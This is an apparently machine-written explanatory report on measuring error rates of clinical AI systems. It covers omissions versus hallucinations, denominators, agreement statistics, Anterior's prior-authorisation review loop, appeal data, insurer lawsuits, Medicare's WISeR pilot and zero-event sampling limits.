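# Evaluating medical AI decisions at scale: review programmes, error rates and safety assurance

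## Clinical AI decisions and how errors in them are counted

A clinical AI decision is an output of an AI system that determines or influences a step in a patient's care or coverage. Insurers use such systems to approve requests for treatment, a company in Utah uses one to renew prescriptions, and clinics use them to draft notes that the next clinician will rely on. Many of the newer systems run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Together, these systems make far more decisions than clinicians could check, so measuring how often a system goes wrong requires examining part of its output and counting the errors. But reviewers disagree about what counts as an error, and the same errors can give a rate near 1% or above 30%, depending on what they are divided by.

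### Who acts on the output

In prior authorisation, an insurer checks whether a treatment meets its coverage criteria before the patient receives it. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 US insurance companies in which 84% used AI or machine learning for a range of tasks that includes these checks. An approval can take effect without human review, but a refusal often needs it. Illinois allows only a clinician to refuse a request on medical grounds, and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes newer laws in Georgia and Iowa that allow AI in the review but require a clinician's involvement before a refusal. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, takes a similar approach in WISeR, a pilot in six states. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in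 its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants automatic approvals wherever possible but that a human clinician must review every refusal.

These rules protect patients from wrong refusals. Neither the patient nor the doctor has reason to complain about a wrong approval, so it comes to light only if someone checks approved requests afterwards. CMS plans to audit determinations in its pilot.

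An AI system can renew prescriptions itself. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes one such system, made by the start-up Doctronic. The patient picks a medicine that a doctor has prescribed before and answers clinical questions, and the system either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or hands the case to a doctor. Handing a case to a human clinician is called escalation. Physicians oversee the early renewals, but the plan is for the system to work alone later.

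An alert system reads the record and flags possible mistakes, but the clinician decides whether to change the plan or dismiss the warning. Advice given directly to a patient, by phone or chat, is riskier because the patient may act on it without a professional checking it first.

Other clinicians rely on the summary of a consultation when they treat the patient. AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the note, which the physician then corrects and approves. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for two months. Of the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians left 14.9% unchanged. Some of those notes were presumably correct and others may have gone unread, but the editing data don't show which.

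### What counts as an error

The most familiar error is a wrong statement, which researchers often call a hallucination when it adds information that is not in the model's source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare AI-drafted notes with transcripts of the consultations. Of the hallucinations they found, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted what someone had said. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses a much wider definition, with seven categories that include outdated facts, invented references, unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore count different kinds of error.

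A wrong action, or error of commission, is a step the system should not have taken or recommended, such as renewing a drug that now interacts with another. An omission is something the system should have included but didn't. Omissions are easy to miss because an incomplete answer reads as smoothly as a complete one, and a reviewer must know what the answer should contain to notice what is missing.

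Omissions also account for much of the danger when a model gives open-ended advice. In the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested language models on 100 cases adapted from real written consultations between generalist doctors and specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports that omissions also predominated in 29 of 30 models. During the initial work-up of a cancer patient, the models omitted necessary decisions at a rate of 33.4% and made wrong ones at a rate of 0.3%. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm by commission and harm by omission separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission score among the models tabulated (0.09), so a test that looked only for wrong statements and wrong actions would have ranked it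 as the safest, but it had the second highest omission score (1.13).

Omissions do not outnumber errors of commission in every task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that recorded medication histories from video and made 36 errors of commission and 10 omissions. A medication list has fixed fields, which probably explains much of the difference. The number of omissions also depends on how strictly the grader reads. Wu and colleagues concede that they often scored an action as missing when the model had implied it but not stated it, and that many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

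Needless escalation, the error of excessive caution, rarely injures anyone directly, but it takes up the patient's time and the clinician hours that the system was supposed to save. Any count of errors has to include it, because a system could avoid every wrong renewal by escalating every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI escalated 28% of cases and that physicians judged 31% of those escalations, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious.

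### What the errors are divided by

Doctors working with Asgari and colleagues checked 450 notes drafted by a 2023 version of GPT-4, long since superseded, and found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. A hospital deciding whether physicians must read every draft needs the rate per note, which was 0.42 hallucinated sentences. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if the hallucinations had fallen at random, roughly 35% of notes would have contained at least one.

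The study calculates its omission rate as a share of transcript sentences (1,712 of 49,590, or 3.45%), a different denominator from the one used for its 1.47% hallucination rate. The notes had nine omissions for every hallucination, although comparing the two percentages suggests a ratio of only a little more than two. Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. They found that 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions were major, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of one hallucination compared with one omission, but the notes had more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84) in total.

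The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, so it does not describe any single system that a clinic might install. One experiment produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes, and another, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54.

Other studies divide by other units. Taylor and colleagues counted by note and found hallucinations in 11.5% and omissions in 18% of the 356 notes that physicians assessed. The video scribe study counted by data point, meaning a single item such as a drug's name or strength, and found errors in 46 of 2,160, or about 2%. For a telephone service, the choice of unit can matter even more. One wrong dose in a call of 40 statements is an error rate of 2.5% per statement and 100% per call. The reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites published hallucination rates for medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences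 between models and tasks surely explain some of that range, but a reader cannot tell how much without knowing the unit behind each rate.

### Severity grades and reference answers

A simple error count gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a tenfold overdose, so most serious reviews also grade each error by how much harm it could do. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five World Health Organization classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The physicians at Davis used a scale from 0 to 5, on which an irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer scored 1 and a false statement that the patient had diabetes scored 4. They rated 5.3% of notes as containing an error of grade 4 or 5. Asgari and colleagues also raised the grade with the number of people affected, rating one death as "major" and several as "catastrophic".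 This approach suits software, which can repeat the same fault across many patients.

All these grades describe the harm an error could cause if nobody corrected it, not how many patients were injured. They also depend on conventions that can change the result. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three physician raters did, and otherwise lowered it by one grade. Under that strict rule, the models they focused on made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In their overall score, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. They chose that ratio because it kept the ranking of models stable, not as an estimate of how much worse a severe error is for the patient.

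To call an output wrong, a reviewer needs something to compare it with, such as a reference answer that expert reviewers have agreed is correct. Asgari and colleagues had two clinicians check each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician resolved disputes. Wu and colleagues had three physicians independently rate each of 4,249 possible actions. At Davis, physicians judged the drafts from their own visits, usually the same day and from memory, and counted as an omission anything missing that they would have included. Entering the ratings in an online form took a median of 38 seconds per note, but each result depends on one physician's habits and recall.

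### Ways of testing

Offline evaluation means running a system on a stored set of cases with reference answers, outside live use. It is repeatable and puts no patient at risk, but it covers only the stored cases. Reference-free evaluation scores an output before any expert has given the right answer, so it can screen live decisions as they happen. An automated judge, a language model that scores another model's output, can do either kind of evaluation. Wu and colleagues used one offline to match each model's advice to the experts' ratings. A judge that screens live decisions has no such ratings to use, so its own mistakes are a further source of error.

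Ad hoc testing is trying a system on whatever cases are at hand, with no defined sample, no stated claim and no plan to repeat it. It can reveal a fault but not how often the fault occurs, because nobody knows what the cases represent. An evaluation programme combines sampling, expert review, scoring and correction for as long as the system is in use. With a defined sample, reviewers can put confidence limits around an error rate, and by repeating the evaluation they can notice when the rate changes.

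The Davis pilot falls between the two. It had a fixed list of errors and a common scale, but the physicians were volunteers, most of them assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested, and the reviewing lasted weeks. Taylor and colleagues treat long-term monitoring as the next task, since both the software and the physicians' vigilance may change. In insurance, California law already requires periodic assessment and revision of AI tools that review requests for coverage, according to KFF.

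### One table, several scores

In this invented example, two reviewers, A and B, each mark the same 1,000 decisions as correct or as errors.

| | B: error | B: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: error** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **A: correct** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the reviewers give the same verdict. Here it is (20 + 920) / 1,000, or 94%. But of the 80 decisions that at least one reviewer flagged as an error, both flagged only 20.

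Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer flags 5% of decisions as errors. If they flagged at random, both would say "error" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases and "correct" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the maximum possible gain over chance. Here the observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

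A can be scored against B's verdicts, which serve as the reference answers. The same method works if A is an automated judge. Precision is the share of A's error flags that B confirms, 20 of 50. Recall is the share of B's error flags that A also raised, again 20 of 50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.40. This calculation treats "error" as the positive class, the answer that the score is about. With "correct" as the positive class, the same verdicts give precision and recall of 920 of 950, and F1 is about 0.97.

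It helps to add a third reviewer who marks every decision as correct without reading it.

| Scored against B | Reviewer A | Reviewer who passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 95% |
| F1, "correct" as positive class | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| F1, "error" as positive class | 0.40 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0 |

The reviewer who reads nothing scores higher on the first two measures than the one who found 20 real errors, because errors are rare. They make up 5% of all decisions in this example (the base rate), so any measure that rewards agreement on correct decisions will be high almost regardless of how the reviewer handles the incorrect ones.

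Kappa also depends on the base rate of errors. Suppose that half of the 1,000 decisions were errors and the reviewers still disagreed on 60, with 470 decisions that both flagged and 470 that both passed. Raw agreement would again be 94%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.88. F1 would be 0.94 whichever class was treated as positive. So neither a kappa of 0.37 nor a raw agreement of 94% is enough to show whether the reviewers were careless or good. An F1 of 0.97 could come from a checker that catches two errors in five or from one that catches none. To tell which, a reader needs to know the positive class and how many errors there were to find.

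## A company case report: reviewing insurance authorisation decisions at Anterior

Anterior, a company in New York, makes AI software that health insurers use to check requests for treatment. In a conference talk, *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (2025), Christopher Lovejoy, a doctor who became an AI engineer at Anterior, described how the company reviews the software's decisions. The talk is a useful description of the workflow but much weaker evidence that it succeeds, because it is the vendor's own account and barely explains how its figures were produced. Courts, government auditors and a Medicare pilot provide outside evidence on automated coverage decisions, but nearly all of it concerns refusals, which Anterior's software does not issue.

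### How prior authorisation works

The doctor's office sends the insurer a request and the patient's records. The insurer's staff compare the records with a guideline, a set of questions that determines whether the plan will pay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's insurance. In these plans, 99% of members need advance approval for some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. The insurers refused 7.7% of the requests in full or in part.

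Most of the work in prior authorisation goes into confirming that a request meets the rules. KLAS Research's *Removing Inefficiencies During Prior Authorization Using an AI-Enabled Clinical Reasoning Engine* (2025) describes WNS-HealthHelp, a Texas company that checks requests for insurers. Each request needed intake staff, nurses and sometimes a physician, and cost $50 to $100 to review. More than 95% of requests were approved.

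Anterior's system, Florence, uses a large language model to read the records and answer the guideline's questions. It then either approves the request or escalates it to a clinician. In a press release, Anterior promises that the AI will never deny care. An escalated request can still be refused, but only by a person. Florence's own errors are therefore wrong approvals and needless escalations.

### From a wrong answer to a reference answer

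In Lovejoy's example of a mistake, a doctor has requested a neck MRI for a patient. One question in the guideline is whether the patient has had an earlier brain MRI "suspicious for" multiple sclerosis. Florence finds a brain scan with bright areas in the white matter, described in the record as consistent with multiple sclerosis, and answers yes. But the patient already has a confirmed diagnosis. Doctors call a finding suspicious when they have not yet confirmed the disease, so the right answer is no.

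Everything Florence cites is in the record, but it misreads the question, so a reviewer who only checked the facts against the record would pass the answer. Lovejoy does not say whether the mistake changed the decision about the neck scan. A patient with established disease might well qualify under a different question, in which case the mistake would count towards the error rate per answer but not the error rate per decision.

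Anterior's own clinicians review cases on a dashboard called Scalpel. It shows the question and its context on the left of the screen, and the medical record and guideline on the right, where the reviewer can see them without scrolling. For the MRI answer, the reviewer would select "incorrect" and write a short critique explaining why.

The critique covers only what is wrong with the original answer, so Anterior combines the two to generate a reference answer, which Lovejoy calls a ground truth. For the MRI case, the reference answer contains the question, the verdict that the criterion is not met, and the reason, which is that the findings reflect a known diagnosis. The reason matters because a later version of Florence could reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as overlooking the scan.

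Collecting reference answers this way takes little extra work, since each one comes from a review the clinician was already doing. It is also less rigorous than using panels of two or three clinicians, as the hospital studies did. Lovejoy mentions no second reader. The reviewer also starts from the AI's answer, and may accept a plausible one more readily than someone answering the question from scratch.

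Anterior collects the reference answers into sets for offline evaluation. It divides them by customer and medical condition, with separate sets for difficult questions, complex cases and cases with ambiguous outcomes. Engineers can run each new version of Florence on the same sets and compare scores over time. But a case enters a set only after a reviewer has found it, and by then the insurer may have acted on the wrong answer. Medical records vary so much that unfamiliar cases keep arriving, and Lovejoy calls relying on offline evaluation alone "playing with fire".

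### Why a fixed share of reviews becomes unaffordable

Lovejoy uses arithmetic to show why human review can't keep up. He assumes a clinician can do 100 reviews a day, which is just under five minutes each in an eight-hour day.

| Decisions per day | Share reviewed | Reviews per day | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 5 |
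| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 50 |

Lovejoy presents these numbers as illustrative ("let's say"). ZenML's *Building Scalable LLM Evaluation Systems for Healthcare Prior Authorization*, a summary of the talk on a software vendor's site, reports the last row as fact, saying that Anterior processes over 100,000 decisions a day. Lovejoy gives no actual daily volume, but he does say that 50 clinicians would have outnumbered the company's entire staff.

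The error frequencies in the talk are hypothetical too. Lovejoy suggests that a mistake like the MRI one might occur once in 1,000 or once in 10,000 cases, which would mean 10 to 100 mistakes a day across 100,000 daily cases. At the lower frequency, reviewing a random 5% of cases would catch one mistake every two days on average and miss 95% of them.

The arithmetic is persuasive if reviews are meant to catch individual mistakes, but less so if they are meant to estimate the overall error rate. The precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the share of decisions they cover, so five hundred well-chosen reviews a day might be enough however many decisions the system makes. Lovejoy uses his table to ask which cases the clinicians should review and how the system performed on all the others.

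### Grading answers before anyone has checked them

Anterior's answer to both questions is reference-free evaluation, which scores each decision as it happens. An automated judge, a logic-based method of estimating confidence, or a combination of the two assigns a confidence grade to Florence's output. The highest grades indicate confidence that Florence is right, and the lowest predict an error. Because Florence can only approve a request or escalate it, a threshold can convert the grade into a predicted correct answer. If Florence approved a request and the grade falls below the threshold, the predicted answer is escalation.

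Anterior uses these predictions to estimate performance across all cases, including those no clinician has seen, and can report the estimate to customers. It prioritises cases for human review when they have a low confidence grade or contextual factors such as an expensive procedure, a risk of bias or a history of errors on similar cases.

Once a clinician has reviewed a case, Anterior can compare the clinician's verdict with the evaluator's, which Lovejoy calls "validating the validator". Engineers use the disagreements to find where the evaluator is unreliable and improve it, and the improved version then selects the next cases for review. He argues that over time fewer cases will be unlike any the company has seen. That may be true for a stable group of customers, but each new insurer has its own guidelines.

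The loop can miss errors that both models make. In the MRI case, if the judge misread "suspicious for" in the same way as Florence, it would give the answer a high grade, the case would drop to the bottom of the queue, and no clinician would correct either model. Regularly reviewing a random sample of the high-confidence cases would eventually expose the problem, but Lovejoy doesn't mention doing this. Without such a sample, clinicians review a selection of the cases that looked doubtful, and agreement on those is weak evidence about errors in the rest.

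After Anterior had gained enough confidence in the evaluator, it could make it part of the live system. A decision with a high grade goes straight back to the insurer. A doubtful one can take any of three routes:

- another AI pipeline, perhaps with more expensive models
- an on-call clinician at Anterior, who reviews the case before the insurer receives the result
- the insurer's own review dashboard, where its staff decide

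This changes the evaluator from a measuring tool into a safety control. Its mistakes become more serious because they can let a wrong approval through, not just produce a misleading performance estimate. The routes also have to be fast enough to meet the response times in Anterior's contracts, so the company can't send every doubtful case to a person.

### The reported results

In the slides for the talk, Lovejoy puts agreement between the AI and human reviewers at 94%, compared with 95% between two human reviewers. He also reports an F1 score of nearly 96% from "a recent study". He says that fewer than ten clinical experts review tens of thousands of cases, while a large competitor has hired more than 800 nurses.

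The agreement figures are hard to interpret because Lovejoy doesn't give the number of cases or say how Anterior chose them. The 94% figure would be more impressive if the cases came from the top of the risk-ordered queue, where they would be harder than average, than if they were routine. He also doesn't make clear whether "the AI" means Florence or the evaluator, though his earlier explanation of alignment suggests the evaluator.

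The F1 score is hard to interpret because Lovejoy does not say whether approval or escalation was the positive class. If it was approval, and 95% of the requests in the study deserved approval, software that approved every request would score about 97%, slightly better than Florence. If it was escalation, Florence's 96% would be an excellent result. The mix of cases in the study could also have been quite different from ordinary use. Lovejoy calls the performance "provably industry-leading" but does not describe the study or give the competitors' scores.

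Lovejoy gives no time period for the staffing figure. At his rate of 100 reviews per clinician per day, nine clinicians could review 20,000 cases in about a month and 90,000 in about five months without an automated judge. The comparison with 800 nurses is no more informative, because he does not say how many requests those nurses handle or whether they do the same job.

He reports no breakdown by severity and no check by anyone outside the company. An insurer would find the number and cost of wrong approvals more useful than either percentage. A patient would want to know how many needless escalations delayed treatment, and for how long.

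In May 2025, KLAS, a firm that researches health software, reported a higher accuracy figure of 99.24%. Its case study covers WNS-HealthHelp's use of Florence for an unnamed Pennsylvania insurer with 550,000 members. The companies began with a limited set of outpatient requests, tested the software outside live use and met weekly to review its decisions. Anterior's clinicians continued to audit a sample of decisions after launch. KLAS reported that accuracy passed 95% within weeks and later rose to 99.24%, and that preliminary data suggested Florence approved about 75% of requests automatically.

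The case study does not define accuracy, but its other numbers rule out 99.24% as the rate at which Florence's choice between approval and escalation matched the final outcome. If more than 95% of these requests eventually deserved approval and Florence approved only 75%, then at least 20% went to a clinician who approved them. The figure probably refers to something narrower, such as the accuracy of the automatic approvals alone or of the answers to individual guideline questions. Anterior has since advertised the figure as "validated" by KLAS, although the case study describes no test that KLAS carried out itself.

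The software's potential reach has grown. Pennic (2026), in *Anterior Integrates Clinical AI into HealthEdge GuidingCare for Utilization Management*, reported that Anterior was building Florence's reasoning into a platform used by more than 70 health plans with over 30 million members in total.

### Overturned refusals are not an error rate

There is far more public data on refusals, because patients and doctors can appeal them. KFF found that they appealed 11.5% of refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, and that the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found a higher reversal rate for requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June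 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests and reversed 95% of the refusals that patients or their providers appealed.

It is tempting to conclude that 80% or 95% of refusals are wrong. But those percentages apply only to refusals that someone appealed.

| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
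| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

Of every 1,000 refusals in the first row, patients or doctors appeal 115 and win about 93. Nobody re-examines the other 885, so the appeals data are compatible with any error rate from 9.3%, if all of those refusals were correct, to 97.8%, if all were wrong.

The appealed cases are also unlikely to be typical. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the evidence is strong, which pushes the success rate above the true error rate. But a frail patient with an excellent case may give up, so the absence of an appeal doesn't show that the refusal was right. HHS OIG took the high reversal rate as a reason to worry about the refusals that nobody appealed. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake, because, as KFF points out, the original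 request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

Estimating the error rate of all refusals requires reviewing a sample of all refusals. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a stratified random sample of 250 refused requests from one week in June 2019, across 15 of the largest insurers. Coding experts reviewed the files, and physicians examined the medical records in a subset of cases. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should probably have been approved. The figure of about 75% that circulated earlier in the debate comes from the inspector general's 2018 work on appealed refusals, as cited by JD Supra, a legal news site.

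KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly 6% of all refusals, compared with the 13% that were wrongful. The comparison is rough, since some reversals rested on new documents, but it suggests that at least half of the patients with a wrongful refusal never got it reversed.

HHS OIG (2022) traced the wrongful refusals in 2019 to insurers' use of stricter criteria than Medicare's, demands for unnecessary documents, and errors by both reviewers and systems, so software was not the main cause. It is fairer to judge an AI system against a human process in which 13% of refusals were wrong than against perfection.

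Reversal rates also vary too much between services to serve as a single measure of decision quality. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports a rate of 36% for long-term care hospitals. For rehabilitation hospitals, the rate ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association. Even perfect appeals data would miss wrong approvals, the error that matters most in Anterior's automatic approvals, because nobody appeals them.

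### The suits over nH Predict and PxDx

The most widely quoted error rate for an insurer's algorithm is an overturn rate of this kind. In November 2023, the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the parent of the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. According to the complaint, as reported in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the tool compares a patient with a database of six million others to predict how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying on the predicted date and disciplined employees who departed from the prediction. They also allege a 90% error rate, based on how many refusals were reversed on review, and say that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

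Together, the plaintiffs' two figures would mean that appeals reversed about 18 of every 10,000 refusals. They provide no information about the 9,980 refusals that nobody appealed. The figures would still support a different complaint, that an insurer can profit from weak refusals if hardly anyone challenges them.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune, in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), that medical directors make its coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan care. In February 2025 the judge held that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) notes that the ruling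 repeats the plaintiffs' reversal rates. These are allegations, and the judge made no finding that they were accurate.

The court has still not decided whether the tool caused wrongful refusals. Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that a March 2026 order granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

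Government investigators at HHS OIG found that naviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing admission requests they reviewed and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal, which lends some weight to the suspicion that it refused too many requests. But these were decisions about admission, whereas the lawsuit concerns when payment stopped, and the investigators did not attribute the refusals to naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict.

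The case against Cigna, another large insurer, is about whether anyone reviewed the refusals at all. Its PxDx process checks whether a treatment matches the diagnosis on the claim. According to a report by the news organisation ProPublica that led to the suit, Cigna's doctors used the process to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Cigna replies that PxDx is a simple sorting process that uses no AI and applies only after the patient has been treated.

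In March 2025 a federal judge in California found that three plaintiffs had no standing, because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not refused their insurance claims. He let other claims in the lawsuit go ahead. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide whether care is necessary, and the judge rejected the argument that an algorithm could decide as long as a director "pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the plaintiffs had stated a valid legal claim and did not determine how many refusals were wrong. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and asked for class certification arguments to run from October 2026 to March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

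The ruling is relevant to any workflow that depends on a clinician's approval. A programme that logs only signatures will count one given after 1.2 seconds as a human decision, even if the clinician barely reviewed the case. Recording how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software would at least reveal the problem.

### WISeR and the price of a refusal

The WISeR pilot has brought AI-assisted prior authorisation to Medicare, a government insurance programme that had used prior authorisation sparingly. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with a different technology company in each state. The pilot targets services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, such as spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*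 (2026) cites a warning from the inspector general that spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years.

Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, the companies may receive payment for refusing a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria, provided that nobody overturns the refusal on resubmission or appeal. In practice, this treats an unchallenged refusal as correct, the same inference that the appeals data cannot support. Challenging a refusal is also difficult. A provider can resubmit the request but, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), can formally appeal only after performing the service and billing for it, at the risk of never being paid.

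CMS requires a clinician to review refusals, and it also reduces payment for low quality scores, which cover the timeliness and accuracy of decisions. But EFF (2026), a digital rights group that obtained about 1,000 pages of CMS records through a lawsuit, found that a low score cuts payment by only 5–10%. The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. Without a review of the refused requests, these high numbers could reflect either bad decisions or a lot of wasteful care.

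Early figures from Texas show how much physician review can matter. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had not passed the first check. It is unknown whether the other 16% should have been refused.

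So far CMS has mostly enforced deadlines and paperwork. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Another had sent no decision letters at all. CMS did question Virtix's "denial patterns", but Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that the corrective plan the agency later required was for missing the 72-hour deadline. Lateness is easier to check than accuracy because it requires only timestamps, not a clinician's review of the file.

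In Ohio, the technology company Innovaccer warned before the launch that its software was unfinished. EFF's records show that it planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. During that time, the state's approval rate would have been 100% and could not have been used to judge the quality of the decisions.

The pilot's future is uncertain. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeal it failed in July on a party-line vote. A House committee has approved a bill that would cut off its funding, and the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

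The pilot has reduced the use of the targeted services. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, in a study summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Over the first six months, visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Expert review of a random sample of refused requests, like the inspector general's, would answer part of that question, but it would not cover patients whose doctors never sent a request because of the new paperwork.

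## Statistical theory: what a sample of reviewed decisions can show

The inspector general's estimate that 13% of refusals were wrong came from a random sample of 250 files, so its margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but detecting rare errors takes a far larger sample. A mistake that is unlikely to appear in 250 files can still happen many times in a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day.

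### When reviewers find no errors

Suppose a system makes errors at a true rate p, and reviewers check n decisions chosen at random. Each decision is correct with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering et al. (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when colleagues reported a series of operations without complications.

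| Random reviews without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors per 100,000 decisions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Utah's prescription pilot uses a threshold of 250 cases, and even finding no errors in 250 cases would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%. The same calculation applies when a company reports no severe errors in simulated patient calls, but the resulting limit on the error rate holds only for calls like the simulated ones.

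The upper limit is not a best estimate of the error rate, since a system that never errs would also produce a clean sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that deliberately cautious limits can cause problems in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with existing knowledge about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that combining several limits compounds their pessimism. If ten equally common classes of drug each have 250 clean reviews, the limit for each class is 1.2%, but the 2,500 reviews together give a limit of 0.12% for the whole service. A single class could still have an error rate above 0.12% if the rates in the other classes were low enough.

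The rule also shows how many reviews it takes to find a rare error. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs in 1 in 10,000 decisions, reviewers need to check about 30,000 random decisions, since 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95. Five clinicians, each working at Lovejoy's rate of 100 reviews a day, would take 60 working days. Over those 60 days, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would make the error about 600 times, or ten times a day. Finding one error would still leave its rate uncertain. With one error in 30,000 reviews, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300.

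### Why flagged cases are not enough

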